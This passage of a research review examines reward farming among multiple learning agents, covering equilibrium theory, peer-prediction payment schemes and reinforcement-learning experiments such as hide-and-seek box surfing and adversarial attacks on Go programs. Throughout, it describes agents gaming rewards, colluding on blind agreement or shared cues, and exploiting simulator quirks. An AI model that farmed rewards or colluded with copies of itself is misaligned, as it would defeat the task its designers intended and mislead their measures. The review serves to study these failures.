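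The reward in the climbing game is the true one, so agents that settle for 7 have failed at their task but have not farmed the reward. The game is evidence that learners can lock each other into a state. If the reward were instead a proxy, with 11 for joint farming and 7 for honest work, the penalty for moving alone would help the designer by discouraging farming, but optimistic learners would still learn to farm every time. Honest reviewers in the agreement game have no such protection. Against a partner that chooses at random, farming earns 0.75 on average and working earns 0.65, so reviewers that begin by exploring at random start to drift towards farming.

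### Cycles in which farming returns

Learning can also keep agents' strategies changing indefinitely. In *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning*, Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017) applied the family of rules studied by Giannou and colleagues to zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss. They proved that if the game has an equilibrium in which both players use all their actions, almost every path of learning returns arbitrarily close to its starting point infinitely often.

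They treat a set of possible starting points like a drop of fluid. As the agents learn, the drop changes shape but keeps its volume, so it can't shrink towards a single point. Another quantity stays constant along each path and keeps the path within a bounded region. Henri Poincaré showed in 1890 that in such a system almost every path keeps returning close to where it started.

We can see what this could mean for reward farming by adding a third strategy, hunting, which earns reward by exposing farmers. A hunter takes a point from a farmer. A worker takes a point from a hunter, because the hunter is penalized for a false accusation. A farmer takes a point from a worker, because farming produces more measured output for less effort. Two agents using the same strategy each score zero.

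Let f, h and w be the probabilities of farming, hunting and working. If two learners start with the same probabilities and follow the replicator equation, then

df/dt = f(w − h), dh/dt = h(f − w), dw/dt = w(h − f).

The product fhw never changes, so the learners stay on a closed loop. Suppose they start with 60 percent farming and 20 percent each of hunting and working. Hunting becomes profitable and spreads, which drives farming down to about 12.6 percent. With so few farmers to catch, hunters lose to workers and become rare. Farming then once again earns more than working and climbs back to 60 percent.

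Over a full loop, the learners farm one third of the time on average. A researcher who ended the experiment at the low point would report that competition had removed most of the farming, and one who ended it at the high point would report the opposite. An agent's *regret* is how much more it would have earned by always playing the single action that was best in hindsight. Low regret wouldn't show that the agents had stopped cycling, because Mertikopoulos and colleagues proved that each agent's average regret shrinks towards zero even while they cycle.

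In a large population that follows the replicator equation, the swings die down if a win adds more to the payoff than a loss subtracts, and the population settles at one third farming. If a loss subtracts more, the swings widen until one strategy becomes so rare that a finite population may lose it. If the hunters disappear while some farmers and workers remain, farming takes over completely and is locked in.

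For farming to disappear reliably, the payoffs have to change. Mertikopoulos and colleagues found that when a zero-sum game has no equilibrium that uses every action, learners abandon the actions that no equilibrium uses and cycle among the others. If an independent check made farmers lose a point to workers, working would beat both alternatives. The only equilibrium would then be for both learners to work, and they would converge to it.

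The proofs about cycling assume continuous time. Real algorithms update in discrete steps, and Giannou and colleagues cite work in which multiplicative weights behaves chaotically even in a game with only one Nash equilibrium.

### Exploration and the long run

Agents that never stop exploring will occasionally explore together and leave even a strict equilibrium. In 1993, Michihiro Kandori, George Mailath and Rafael Rob, and separately Peyton Young, used this to predict which equilibrium a population would favour over a very long time. They counted how many agents, at minimum, must explore at once to move the population out of each equilibrium. As the rate of exploration approaches zero, the population spends nearly all its time in the equilibrium that is hardest to leave, which is called *stochastically stable*.

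Consider a group of 20 reviewers in the agreement game. In each round, every reviewer chooses the best response to the share of the group that farmed in the previous round, but has a 5 percent chance of doing the opposite. To leave joint working, at least eight reviewers must farm in the same round, because eight is the smallest number above 37.5 percent of 20. Leaving joint farming takes at least 13 reviewers working at once. The average waiting times are approximately:

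| Reviewers | Rounds before joint working ends | Rounds before joint farming ends |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 44 | 33,000 |
| 10 | 970 | 12 million |
| 20 | 350,000 | 1.5 trillion |

Over a long enough period, the group of 20 would farm in all but about one round in four million. Greater accuracy would not reverse this. Even perfect reviewers would earn only 1 point each for working together, the same as for farming together, so the two equilibria would be equally hard to leave.

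An independent check has a much larger effect. The average deduction of 0.2 considered earlier, which raises the threshold to 62.5 percent, swaps the two columns of waiting times. In the replicator model it could not return a farming population to honest work, but when learners keep exploring, it makes honest work the favoured state in the long run.

The waiting times limit the practical value of both predictions. For a large group, the starting point matters far more than the long-run prediction. A group of five might start farming within a single training run, but 20 reviewers who begin by working would probably keep working for hundreds of thousands of rounds. With 200 reviewers, the expected wait exceeds 10^40 rounds.

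The waits would be longer still if the reviewers based their choices on more than one round. A coincidence lasting one round has little effect on an average over thousands. *Soft Decentralized Expected SARSA* (Martucci, Meylahn and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that explore at a constant rate but revise their behaviour only after large batches of experience. It proves that they converge to an equilibrium if the batches are large enough and the game is *weakly acyclic* (from any starting point, some sequence of best responses by single agents leads to an equilibrium). The agreement game meets this condition.

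Another objection is that real exploration isn't uniform. Suppose working reviewers try farming in 1 percent of rounds, while farming reviewers try working in 20 percent. A group of 20 would then leave joint farming after about 66,000 rounds on average and joint working after about 88 billion, so honest work would last much longer. If both rates approach zero in a fixed proportion, joint farming still lasts longer in the limit, because leaving it takes 13 experiments and leaving joint working takes eight. But if the rate of trying farming shrinks as the square of the rate of trying working, each of those eight experiments counts as two. Leaving joint working then takes the equivalent of 16 experiments, compared with 13 for leaving joint farming, so joint working lasts longer.

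Common exploration methods may instead favour joint farming. Claus and Boutilier used Boltzmann exploration, in which an agent is less likely to try actions that look worse. A lone reviewer loses 0.5 by leaving joint farming but only 0.3 by leaving joint working, so under this method reviewers who are farming would try honest work less often than reviewers who are working would try farming. Designers also often reduce exploration during training. If exploration falls quickly enough, the agents may stay permanently in the first equilibrium they reach, and the long-run prediction no longer applies.

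### Which equilibrium learners reach

Researchers have recently examined more closely how a learning algorithm's design changes the basins of attraction. Martucci and colleagues compared hard updates, where an agent switches at once to its newly learned best response, with soft updates, where it moves its estimates only part of the way. They studied a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which players can react to the previous round. For some settings, this game has both a cooperative equilibrium, in which players punish defection, and an equilibrium in which both always defect.

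Slowing the updates did not change the equilibria, but it changed how likely the agents were to reach each one. It increased cooperation in some conditions and defection in others. The effect depended on how much the competing actions differed in value, because a slowly learning agent abandons its current action sooner when the alternative looks much better than when it looks slightly better.

The same mechanism would favour farming in the agreement game. Suppose one reviewer farms and the other works, and each initially rates its own action 0.3 points above the alternative. The worker will learn that farming would earn it 0.5 points more, and the farmer that working would earn it 0.3 points more. With small updates of equal size, the worker's preference reverses first and both end up farming. With hard updates, the result depends on which reviewer revises first, so the pair ends up farming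 only half the time if each is equally likely to go first.

Learners can also influence which basin they enter by taking each other's learning into account. Shcherbinin, Redina and colleagues (2026), in *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry*, tested Meta-MAPG, a method in which each agent accounts for how its behaviour will change its partner's future updates. One test used the Stag Hunt, where two hunters do best by pursuing a stag together, but each can catch a hare alone. Ordinary learners reached cooperation from 27.0 percent of a grid of starting points, and Meta-MAPG learners from 42.6 percent. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, methods that anticipated the partner's learning reached cooperation in 32 to 37 percent of cases, against 8 percent for ordinary learners.

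An agent that considered only its own future learning didn't gain this advantage, so the improvement came from anticipating the partner. The method can also make the agents settle slightly away from the original equilibrium. Shcherbinin and colleagues therefore recommend phasing out the correction once the agents have entered the desired basin.

Shcherbinin and colleagues count a run as successful if it reaches an equilibrium that meets an outside standard, such as the highest payoff. Cooperation meets that standard in the Stag Hunt, and joint farming would meet it in the agreement game. If the method also helped agents reach the higher-payoff equilibrium in the agreement game, it would make lock-in more likely. They did not test a game in which the reward departs from the intended task.

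### From small games to neural networks

Most of these theorems concern agents that choose from a short list of actions and adjust the probability of each one separately. When an agent uses a neural network, its behaviour depends on many shared weights, so learning to farm in one situation can change what it does in others. Such agents also usually make long sequences of decisions, and a farm that takes hundreds of coordinated steps may be a strict equilibrium that no agent ever finds by exploring.

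The stability conditions also fit networks poorly. The local convergence result that Shcherbinin and colleagues build on assumes that learning pulls an agent back from every nearby setting of its parameters. But a network can often produce the same behaviour with different weights, and no reward pulls it from one such setting to another. These theorems also require step sizes to shrink on a schedule, whereas a training run is finite and may keep its step size large until near the end.

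Shcherbinin and colleagues tried their method on neural networks in several coordination environments, including the cooking game Overcooked. The results broadly supported the view that anticipating a partner's learning affects which equilibrium the agents reach. But they were noisy and depended heavily on a few extreme runs, and the researchers call them preliminary.

The theorems assume that each agent adjusts its own strategy, but in self-play where all the agents are current copies of one network, a single update changes every agent at once. A large enough update could move a whole group of honest reviewers past the 37.5 percent threshold, even though none of them would have gained by starting to farm alone.

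## Payment for agreement: simulations and human experiments

The two reviewers who earn a point for matching verdicts are paid under a simple form of *peer prediction*, a way of paying people for reports that the payer cannot verify. For example, a website might pay diners to report whether a restaurant is noisy, or an online course might reward students for grading one another's essays. The payer bases each person's payment on how their report compares with other people's. Peer prediction is a direct test of lock-in because each participant's reward depends on what the others do, and they can often all earn the maximum by always giving the same answer.

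The simplest scheme, *output agreement*, pays a fixed amount for every match. The ESP game used it to collect labels for images. *Incentives to Counter Bias in Human Computation* (Faltings, Pu and colleagues, 2014) reports that players could score by entering very common labels, which a partner was likely to enter too. The remedy was a list of "taboo words" that earned nothing.

More elaborate schemes adjust the payments so that honest reporting is a strict equilibrium. But Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett (2016), in *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal*, point out that honest reporting is typically not the equilibrium with the highest expected payoff.

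### Subtracting blind agreement

A payer who sees verdicts on only one document can't tell two reviewers who both read it from two who approve everything. Verdicts on several documents reveal the difference, because when reviewers approve everything, one's verdict on a document also matches the other's verdict on a different document. *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* (Dasgupta and Ghosh, 2013) uses this difference to set payments. A reviewer earns a point for matching a partner's verdict on the same document. The rule then subtracts the agreement expected from how often each of them approves and rejects other documents. In the simplest version, the reviewer loses a point if its verdict on one document matches its partner's verdict on an unrelated one.

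Suppose again that half the documents are faulty and that two honest reviewers agree on 80 percent of them. The average rewards per document are:

| What both reviewers do | Matches on the same document | Matches on different documents | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve everything | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Toss a coin | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Read and report honestly | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Reject the longer half of the documents | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

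For yes-or-no reports, Dasgupta and Ghosh proved that working hard and reporting honestly is an equilibrium and that no other equilibrium pays more. Two reviewers who read carefully and then reverse every verdict also earn 0.3, because the rule measures only how their reports correlate.

With the correction, a lone honest reviewer among reviewers who approve everything earns 0, the same as they do, so joint approval is no longer a strict equilibrium. It becomes strict again if reading takes effort, because an effort equivalent to losing 0.04 points per document leaves the lone honest reviewer at −0.04. When a share x of the population approves everything, honest reviewers earn 0.3(1 − x) − 0.04, which is positive only while x is below about 87 percent.

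Dasgupta and Ghosh let the payer multiply all the rewards to cover the cost of effort. Rewards ten times as large would raise that threshold to almost 99 percent. The payer needs larger rewards when faults are rare, too. With one faulty document in a hundred and equally accurate reviewers, an honest pair earns only about 0.012 per document before any scaling. (The paper's simplified formula for the honest reward is too small by a factor of two, which does not affect the proof.)

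They also found a way to remove the remaining lock-in. If every document has some chance, however small, of going to a trusted reviewer who reports honestly and is right more than half the time, honest work is essentially the only equilibrium, even if the payer doesn't know who the trusted reviewers are. With rewards ten times as large, a reader surrounded by reviewers who approve everything would do better by working honestly even if only 2 percent of its partners were trusted readers as accurate as itself.

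### A cue both reviewers can see

Even with the correction, reviewers who reject long documents earn more than honest reviewers, as the last row of the table shows. If length has nothing to do with faults, these reviewers aren't doing the task. Frongillo, Kash and Monroe (2025), in *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports*, mention a similar case in which graders base their reports on the first word of an essay. Dasgupta and Ghosh's proof does not cover such cues, because an agent in their model can base its report only on its own judgement of the document or on chance.

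The correction has no effect on this kind of farm. Honest reviewers and reviewers who judge by length both reject half the documents, so the rule subtracts 0.5 from the payoff for every pairing and leaves the differences between payoffs unchanged. Farming therefore takes over above the same 37.5 percent threshold as under the plain agreement reward. The correction removes farms in which the answer never varies, but not those in which it varies with something easy to observe, such as length.

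### Simulated populations

*Measuring Performance Of Peer Prediction Mechanisms Using Replicator Dynamics* (Shnayder, Frongillo and Parkes, 2016) compared seven schemes by letting populations evolve under the replicator equation. With two possible answers, each agent either reported honestly, always answered 0 or always answered 1. The paper examined which starting mixtures of these strategies led to a fully honest population.

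Output agreement did badly. In one of the researchers' examples, honest agents agree 75 percent of the time and see a 1 slightly more often than a 0. The payoffs imply that "always answer 1" takes over from honest reporting once about 31 percent of the population uses it, if nobody always answers 0. The researchers plotted several runs in which at least half the population started out honest, and in some of them everyone still ended up giving the same answer.

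An earlier scheme by Radu Jurca and Boi Faltings was designed to prevent this by paying the most for agreeing with a majority of partners but not all of them. If everyone gives the same answer, each agent can gain by switching, so unanimity is not an equilibrium. In the simulations, the scheme made little difference because populations drifted to stable mixtures very close to unanimity.

Under the multi-task correction, honest reporting came to dominate from every starting mixture that contained it. This agrees with the table above when effort carries no penalty, which is the relevant case because Shnayder and colleagues did not penalize honest agents for the effort of observing.

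With three or more possible answers, a population can also lose information gradually. Suppose graders choose between 0, 1 and 2 and often confuse 0 with 1. If they report 0 in both cases, they agree more often but tell the payer less. In one example, which extended the correction directly to three answers, this habit came to dominate from almost every starting mix of strategies. Another scheme, *correlated agreement*, pays for any two answers that tend to occur together, even if they differ, so merging 0 and 1 earns exactly as much as honest reporting. The population became honest only because dishonest strategies that still require looking at the work carried a tiny added cost.

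The researchers fitted their models to 325,523 grades that students gave one another in 17 online courses to get realistic error rates. For each of 104 grading questions, they tried 100 random starting mixtures. Correlated agreement was among the most reliable schemes. A rival scheme did about as well in theory but needed far more graders per assignment than courses usually have. The researchers assumed that the students' grades were honest, and no simulated student could grade by a shared cue such as length.

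### Two learners and borderline cases

*Peer Prediction for Learning Agents* (Feng, Yu and Chen, 2022) replaced the large population with two learners who face an endless series of tasks. In each round, a learner gains a point for matching its partner's current report and loses one for matching the partner's previous report. Each learner can report honestly, reverse its answer, always say 1 or always say 0.

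They first proved that low regret does not guarantee honesty. Under any payment scheme that uses a limited number of past rounds, two learners can follow a prearranged series of reports that ignores the tasks, and both still have low regret. They then proved that two learners that choose by each option's accumulated reward, as in multiplicative weights with a fixed step size, end up either both honest or both reversing every answer.

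The proof depends on two cancellations. A learner that always says 1 gains a point whenever its partner says 1 and loses that point in the next round, so its total stays between −1 and 1. The totals for honesty and reversal always sum to zero, so at least one of them is zero or higher, and the learner chooses that option at least a quarter of the time. If one learner is honest while the other reverses, both lose reward on average until one of them changes. Once both have built up a large total for the same option, each learner's choice keeps rewarding the other's.

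Feng and colleagues later corrected the theorem by adding the condition that the chance of choosing anything but the leading option must shrink fast enough as the lead grows. Their simulations add little support for the theorem, because the simulated observations violated one of its assumptions and the measure of success also counted pairs that had settled on a fixed answer.

A penalty for effort would also undermine the argument. If honesty and reversal each lost 0.04 per round, their combined total would fall by 0.08 every round. Both of their totals could then drop below those for fixed answers, and learners who started out approving everything might never stop.

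Frongillo, Kash and Monroe questioned a different assumption, that agents observe only what they report. A reviewer usually forms a finer impression than "approve" or "reject". In their main example, each reviewer sees a score equal to the document's quality plus a personal error, both drawn from normal distributions centred on zero. Suppose the payer asks reviewers to approve everything above 0.1. A reviewer who sees 0.11 should approve. But its partner's score is likely to be nearer the average, which gives the partner only about a 48 percent chance of approving, so rejecting pays better.

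Reviewers just above the line therefore start to reject, which raises the line in practice. The same reasoning applies to the new line, so under output agreement it keeps moving until everybody rejects everything. A line at exactly zero is an equilibrium, but any small error starts the drift. Shnayder and colleagues had found that a mostly honest population could resist fixed answers under output agreement. Here it can't, because reviewers can depart from honesty gradually, one borderline case at a time.

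The multi-task correction reverses the drift in this example. The line returns to zero from any finite starting point, and fixed answers become unstable. But the payer can't choose where the line ends up, so reviewers will reject half the documents even if the payer wanted them to reject only the worst tenth. They are reading carefully and reporting something real, but they aren't doing the intended task. Frongillo and colleagues suggest asking reviewers to report on three levels and converting the reports to two levels afterwards, which gives the payer more stable lines to choose from.

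### A Halloween game

Simulated agents follow the rule the researcher gives them, so it matters whether people behave the same way. *Trick or Treat* (Gao, Mao and colleagues, 2014) reports the first controlled online experiment on a peer prediction scheme, with nearly 2,000 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs.

In the game, players were children collecting sweets on Halloween. Each round, the group visited a house of type A or type B, with equal probability. M&M's made up 20 percent of the sweets at type A and 70 percent at type B, and the rest were gummy bears. Each player privately received one sweet and told a clown its kind. The clown could not check the claims, so he paid each player by comparing them. Groups of three or four stayed together for 20 or 30 rounds. Players could not talk, but they saw a summary of the others' earlier claims. Each earned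 a dollar plus a bonus equal to their average reward.

| Payment rule | Pay if all always make the same claim | Average pay if all are honest | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match one partner, M&M's pay more | $1.50 or $1.20 | $0.91 | About 46% of groups ended with everyone claiming M&M's |
| Match one partner, both claims pay the same | $1.50 | $0.98 | 36% ended with everyone claiming gummy bears |
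| Match most partners but not all | $0.80 | $0.90 | No group became honest, under 5% settled on a fixed three-to-one split |
| The same, with very low pay for unanimity | $0.15 | $0.50 | No group became honest, under 2% became unanimous |
| Flat payment, playing alone | $0.90 | $0.90 | Two thirds of players were honest throughout |

Under the first rule, the share of groups in which everyone claimed M&M's rose from 8 percent to about 46 percent within 20 rounds. A third of the players claimed M&M's throughout, and another third switched to doing so. Only about 5 percent of groups ended up honest. When both claims paid the same, more players began honestly, but most of those who later changed switched to claiming gummy bears. Gummy bears made up 55 percent of the sweets, and players said in the exit survey that they had noticed this and used it to coordinate.

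The payoffs made honesty fragile. In a large population, always claiming M&M's becomes more profitable than honesty under the first rule once about 21 percent of players do it. Under the second rule, the threshold for always claiming gummy bears is about 15 percent. In a group of three, one such player is enough to make honesty less profitable for the other two, because that player is half of each one's possible partners.

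Under the third and fourth rules, players neither settled as a group on a way to farm the reward nor became honest. Many seem to have answered more or less at random. Under the fourth rule they averaged $0.57, more than the $0.50 they would have earned by reporting honestly, so the rule made honesty pay better than unanimity but not better than every alternative.

Gao and colleagues conclude that peer prediction may do harm where being honest is no harder than being strategic. The players' behaviour under flat payment is strong evidence that most of them were willing to be honest when nothing discouraged it. But those players also played alone and saw nobody else's claims, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of payment. Flat pay might also work less well on a tedious task, where the easiest answer is a careless one.

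### When paying for agreement helped

In other experiments, payment for agreement improved people's work. Faltings and colleagues describe one by Aaron Shaw, John Horton and Daniel Chen, in which workers classified the content of a website. Of the many incentives tested, those based on agreement were the most effective. In another, by Huang and Fu, workers counted the nouns in a list of 30 words. A bonus for matching one randomly chosen worker raised accuracy more than a bonus for matching the known answer.

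Faltings and colleagues asked workers to count the cameras, phones and binoculars in a photograph of a crowd. The true number was 34. Without any hint, the workers' average was off by about 1. When the researchers told workers in the instructions that such images contained 60 devices on average, the error grew to about 5.6. They then tested the *peer truth serum*, which pays workers for matching another worker's answer and pays more if that answer had seemed unlikely beforehand. They report that it corrected the bias and raised accuracy by up to 80 percent.

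Faltings and colleagues argue that the Halloween result may not carry over to ordinary online work, because it came from a repeated game that took little effort. Shnayder and colleagues add that the counting task had many possible answers, which makes it harder for workers to settle on one. A worker who counts devices once, without seeing anyone else's count, has little to go on except the photograph, so the true answer is the easiest one to agree on. In the Halloween game, players had only two possible claims to choose from and watched one become popular.

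The serum can also be farmed. If a value made up 1 percent of earlier answers, two workers who both reported it would each earn 100 times the basic amount. Faltings and colleagues acknowledge that everyone could coordinate on a very unlikely value, and propose computing the frequencies from a batch of tasks and keeping those frequencies hidden from the workers. This works only if the workers don't learn from their pay which answers are rare.

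### Are trained agents like paid workers?

Agents in training usually resemble the Halloween players more than the people who counted devices. They meet the same partners repeatedly, and each reward changes what they do next. A training run may also last far more than 20 rounds. An agent that never sees its partners' reports can still learn which answer is popular, because that answer earns more. A neural network can also gradually change how it treats borderline cases, as the drifting reviewers do.

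Most of the players on flat pay told the truth without being paid for it, while a network reports honestly at the start only if earlier training has taught it to. But people can also work out the best fixed answer from a payment table before the first round. A learning program has to find it by trial and error, although that doesn't take long with two possible answers.

In the models behind these schemes, two honest workers make separate errors, so the truth is what their reports have in common. The greatest difference is that two copies of one network tend to make the same errors and notice the same irrelevant cues. In the extreme case, they agree on every document, whether they are right or wrong. If they reject half the documents, the multi-task rule pays them 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 each, the most that any pair can average under it, and becoming more accurate would not raise their pay.

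## Experiments with game-playing agents

In a zero-sum game, one side's gain is the other's loss, so two agents can't both earn the maximum by making the same mistakes, as two copies of a network can under an agreement reward. When one team finds an exploit that earns points, the other is rewarded for learning to counter it. Much of the optimism about rivals breaking up exploits comes from experiments with such games, in which researchers trained agents over thousands or millions of matches and recorded which strategies appeared and disappeared.

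### Hide-and-seek

In *Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained teams of hiders and seekers by self-play in a simulated physical world with walls, movable boxes and two ramps. Each team has one to three agents, which can grab objects and lock them in place. Only the team that locked an object can unlock it. At each step the hiders gain a point if all of them are out of sight and lose a point if a seeker can see any of them, while the seekers get the opposite. Agents earn nothing for using objects. During the first 40 percent of a game nobody scores and the seekers can't move, so the hiders have time to prepare.

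The teams went through six stages. At first the hiders ran and the seekers chased them. After about 25 million games, the hiders learned to build shelters from boxes and lock them. About 75 million games later, the seekers learned to drag a ramp to the shelter and jump in. The hiders needed only another 10 million games to learn to move the ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them there before building.

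The researchers expected the sequence to end there, but by 380 million games the seekers had learned to bring a box to a locked ramp, climb onto the box and "surf" on it to the shelter. The simulator let agents move themselves even when they were not touching the ground, so an agent that gripped the box beneath it moved the box too. The hiders then learned to lock all the boxes before building.

This counter only partly worked. The hiders' reward kept falling even after they discovered it, probably because teams of one or two often ran out of time to lock every box. Teams of three locked 36 percent more boxes than single hiders.

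Other exploits turned out differently. In its summary of the work, the technology news site Packt Hub lists two tricks with ramps and the hiders' habit of running away.

| Exploit | Used by | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Surfing on a box | Seekers | Hiders learned to lock the boxes, but small teams often ran out of time |
| Running away endlessly with a box | Hiders | The designers added a penalty of 10 points for going too far outside the play area |
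| Forcing ramps out of the play area | Hiders | None of the six stages counters it; in a simpler version of the game, the designers penalised taking objects outside |
| Running at a wall with a ramp to launch into the air | Seekers | Hiders learned to lock the ramps at the edge of the play area, which would also stop seekers from taking one to a wall |

The seekers lost points when hiders ran away, so they had a reason to stop them. But a reason to stop an exploit is not enough if the agents have no effective counter or never find one.

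In a variant of the game, the researchers scattered food around the middle of a room, rewarded the seekers for collecting it and penalised the hiders by the same amount. They hoped the hiders would build a large fort around the food. Instead, during the preparation phase, when the seekers couldn't move, the hiders pushed them into a corner and walled them in with boxes. The researchers tried different penalties for hiders that went near the walls, but the hiders still trapped the seekers. Under the strictest penalty, the hiders stayed near the centre and pushed the seekers with a long box.

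Opponents also don't distinguish exploits from fair play. The hiders learned to stop whatever lost them points, so they locked objects in response to both ramp climbing, which was a legitimate move, and surfing, which relied on a quirk of the simulator.

Even with a rival, the agents sometimes developed only a short sequence of strategies. When the researchers removed the walls and put one agent on each team, only two stages emerged, and the hiders ended up running around behind boxes as shields.

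### Capture the Flag

The hide-and-seek agents learned from the same score that decided the game. In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) gave their agents a proxy reward in addition to the reward for winning. They trained 30 agents together on a version of Quake III Arena in which two teams of two try to carry each other's flag back to their own base. The team with more captures after five minutes wins. Each agent makes 4,500 decisions in a match, and agents rewarded only for the final result learned nothing.

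Each of the 30 agents therefore had its own internal reward, a list of weights for 13 events such as picking up the flag, capturing it, or tagging an opponent, which sends that opponent back to base. Learning took place on two levels:

- On the inner level, each agent learned by trial and error to maximise the expected sum of γ^t w(ρ_t). Here ρ_t is the event at step t, w(ρ_t) is the weight the agent gives it, and γ = 0.99 slightly discounts later rewards.
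- On the outer level, the training program adjusted the weights to increase the probability of winning. It regularly compared pairs of agents using their match results. A sufficiently weak agent copied the stronger one's network, weights and learning settings, and the program occasionally raised or lowered a copied value by 20 percent.

Suppose one agent's internal reward is 10 for picking up the flag and 1 for capturing it. The agent might learn to pick up the flag as often as possible and rarely bring it home. Its internal reward could be the highest in the population, but the outer level does not use that number. If the agent keeps losing to one that values captures more, it will eventually copy that agent's weights and behaviour.

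This would work even if all 30 agents were farming pickups. Each would still win about half its matches, so the average win rate would not reveal a problem. But the first agent to bring flags home regularly would win most of its matches, and the others would start copying it. By contrast, an honest reviewer among reviewers who approve everything loses reward, so the others have no reason to copy it.

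The results fit this account but do not prove it. During training, the agents' relative weight on picking up the flag fell, while their reward for tagging an opponent and their penalty for an opponent's capture both doubled. Jaderberg and colleagues also trained a population with fixed weights from the game's scoring system, which awards 6 points for a capture and 1 for a pickup. In a test without opponents, these agents scored 14 flags per match, while similar agents with evolved weights scored 23.

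But the fixed weights were sensible, and the researchers never gave the population a deliberately bad internal reward. The evolving weights started at random sizes but with sensible signs, such as positive for capturing a flag and negative for being tagged. A change of 20 percent can't change a weight's sign, so selection never had to correct a wrong one. The weight on pickups may also have fallen only because this reward helps beginners more than experts. The researchers acknowledge that the copying process is greedy and that keeping the population diverse is difficult, so a population could settle on weights that only look good early on.

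They also sorted the agents' play automatically into 32 types of behaviour. Following a teammate who was carrying the flag became common midway through training and then mostly disappeared. The researchers did not establish why the habit faded. Agents could earn internal reward when a teammate captured the flag, so followers may have been free-riding until competition eliminated the habit, but they may also have been protecting the carrier.

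Another behaviour, which the researchers call "opponent base camping", appeared early. The agent waits in the opponents' base to take the flag as soon as it reappears. Despite the name, this isn't reward farming; human players also use the tactic to win.

Population training left some weaknesses in place. Two professional game testers practised as a team against a fixed pair of the trained agents on one complex map that the agents had not seen in training. After six hours they could win consistently by working out which routes the agents preferred and avoiding them. When the map changed every game, they won only 25 percent of the time.

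### When partners learn only to beat each other

In *Territory Paint Wars*, Singh (2026) measured how severe such weaknesses can become when two agents train only against each other. The agents move around a grid of 100 tiles and paint the ones they step on. They can also lock a tile so that the opponent can't repaint it. The agent with more tiles after 250 steps wins. An agent earns 0.1 points for each tile it gains, 0.5 for each tile it locks, and 1 for winning. It is penalized 1 point for losing.

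After 8,000 training games, one agent won 73.5 percent of its games against an opponent that chose its actions at random. After 12,000 games, it won only 21.6 percent. Its win rate against its training partner did not show this decline, because the two agents were changing together and the rate stayed near 50 percent throughout.

Singh describes the result as a Nash equilibrium between two overspecialised policies, but it can't be one if winning is all that matters. In a symmetric zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy at least breaks even on average against any opponent, because otherwise the opponent could gain by changing. Here the training partner could have won more than three quarters of its games by acting at random, but it didn't find this better strategy.

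The training reward complicates this argument because it isn't zero-sum. Two agents that each painted and locked half the board would earn 30 points apiece, far more than the single point for winning. A partner that switched to random actions might therefore have won more games while earning less reward.

Singh's remedy, *opponent mixing*, replaces the training partner with the random opponent in 20 percent of games. Over ten training runs with opponent mixing, the win rate against the random opponent averaged 77.1 percent and ranged from 55.7 to 93.9 percent. Opponent mixing resembles sending a few documents to a trusted reviewer, because part of the agent's reward comes from a partner that doesn't adapt to it.

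The evidence is thin. It comes from one researcher and one small game, and the collapse to 21.6 percent comes from a single run. The test used the same random opponent as the training, so the agents may have learned to beat it without becoming better against others. A test against a different kind of opponent would help settle this.

An earlier version of the experiment was closer to reward farming. A programming error rewarded agents for every locked tile at every step, instead of once per lock. An agent that locked five tiles at step 50 would collect 50 points for them by the end of the game, while winning earned nothing. After 84,000 games against an adapting opponent, the agent won only 26.8 percent of its games against the random opponent. Competition did not correct the problem, but the program had four other faults at the time, so the effect of the lock bonus alone is unclear.

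A proxy reward isn't always harmful. After fixing the faults and adding opponent mixing, Singh trained one agent with no reward for winning. It won 87.1 percent of its games against the random opponent, because gaining and locking tiles was a good enough proxy for winning.

### Leagues and the weakness in Go programs

Larger projects choose training opponents more systematically. AlphaStar, a program for the strategy game StarCraft II, achieved a rating above 99.8 percent of officially ranked human players, according to *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2019). It trained in a league of agents that adapted to one another. KDnuggets' *The Reinforcement-Learning Methods that Allow AlphaStar to Outcompete Almost All Human Players* (2019) describes three groups:

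- Main agents train against themselves and against frozen earlier versions of every agent in the league.
- Main exploiters train only against the main agents.
- League exploiters train against the frozen earlier versions.

The frozen versions make the main agents less likely to forget how to beat old strategies and fall into the cycles that learning theory describes. A main exploiter needs only to find a weakness in the current main agents, even if it isn't good at StarCraft in general. This gives the main agents an incentive to fix the weakness. After an exploiter adds a frozen copy to the league, the training program can reset the exploiter to its starting network so that it begins a new search.

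Exploiters can help only with the weaknesses they find. *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* reports that exploiters given specific goals are much better at finding weaknesses than AlphaStar's original exploiters.

Research on Go shows that self-play can leave exploitable weaknesses even in very strong programs. The program KataGo learned Go by self-play and became stronger than the best human players. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained another program specifically to beat KataGo, and it won more than 97 percent of games. It won by leading KataGo into serious blunders rather than by playing Go well. The same strategy worked against other superhuman Go programs without further training.

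The weakness has been hard to fix. In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences: training on hand-built positions, repeated training against new attackers, and a different type of neural network. Some stopped known attacks, but none withstood newly trained attackers. Most of the reliable new attacks were variations on the old one.

KataGo was trained to win and lost these games, so it wasn't farming its reward. Its weakness probably persisted because its training partners had the same weakness and so rarely exploited it. A partner that did exploit it would have won more, so stable incentives don't explain why the weakness persisted. A reward farm that a rival could easily disrupt could persist in the same way if self-play never leads any rival to the disruptive move.

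### Games in which both players can gain

When a game isn't zero-sum, agents can settle into a joint solution that is poor for everyone. In *Discovering Diverse Multi-Agent Strategic Behavior via Reward Randomization*, Tang, Yu and colleagues (2021) address this problem by training agents in many copies of a game with randomly altered rewards, testing the resulting policies in the original game, and continuing to train the best of them there.

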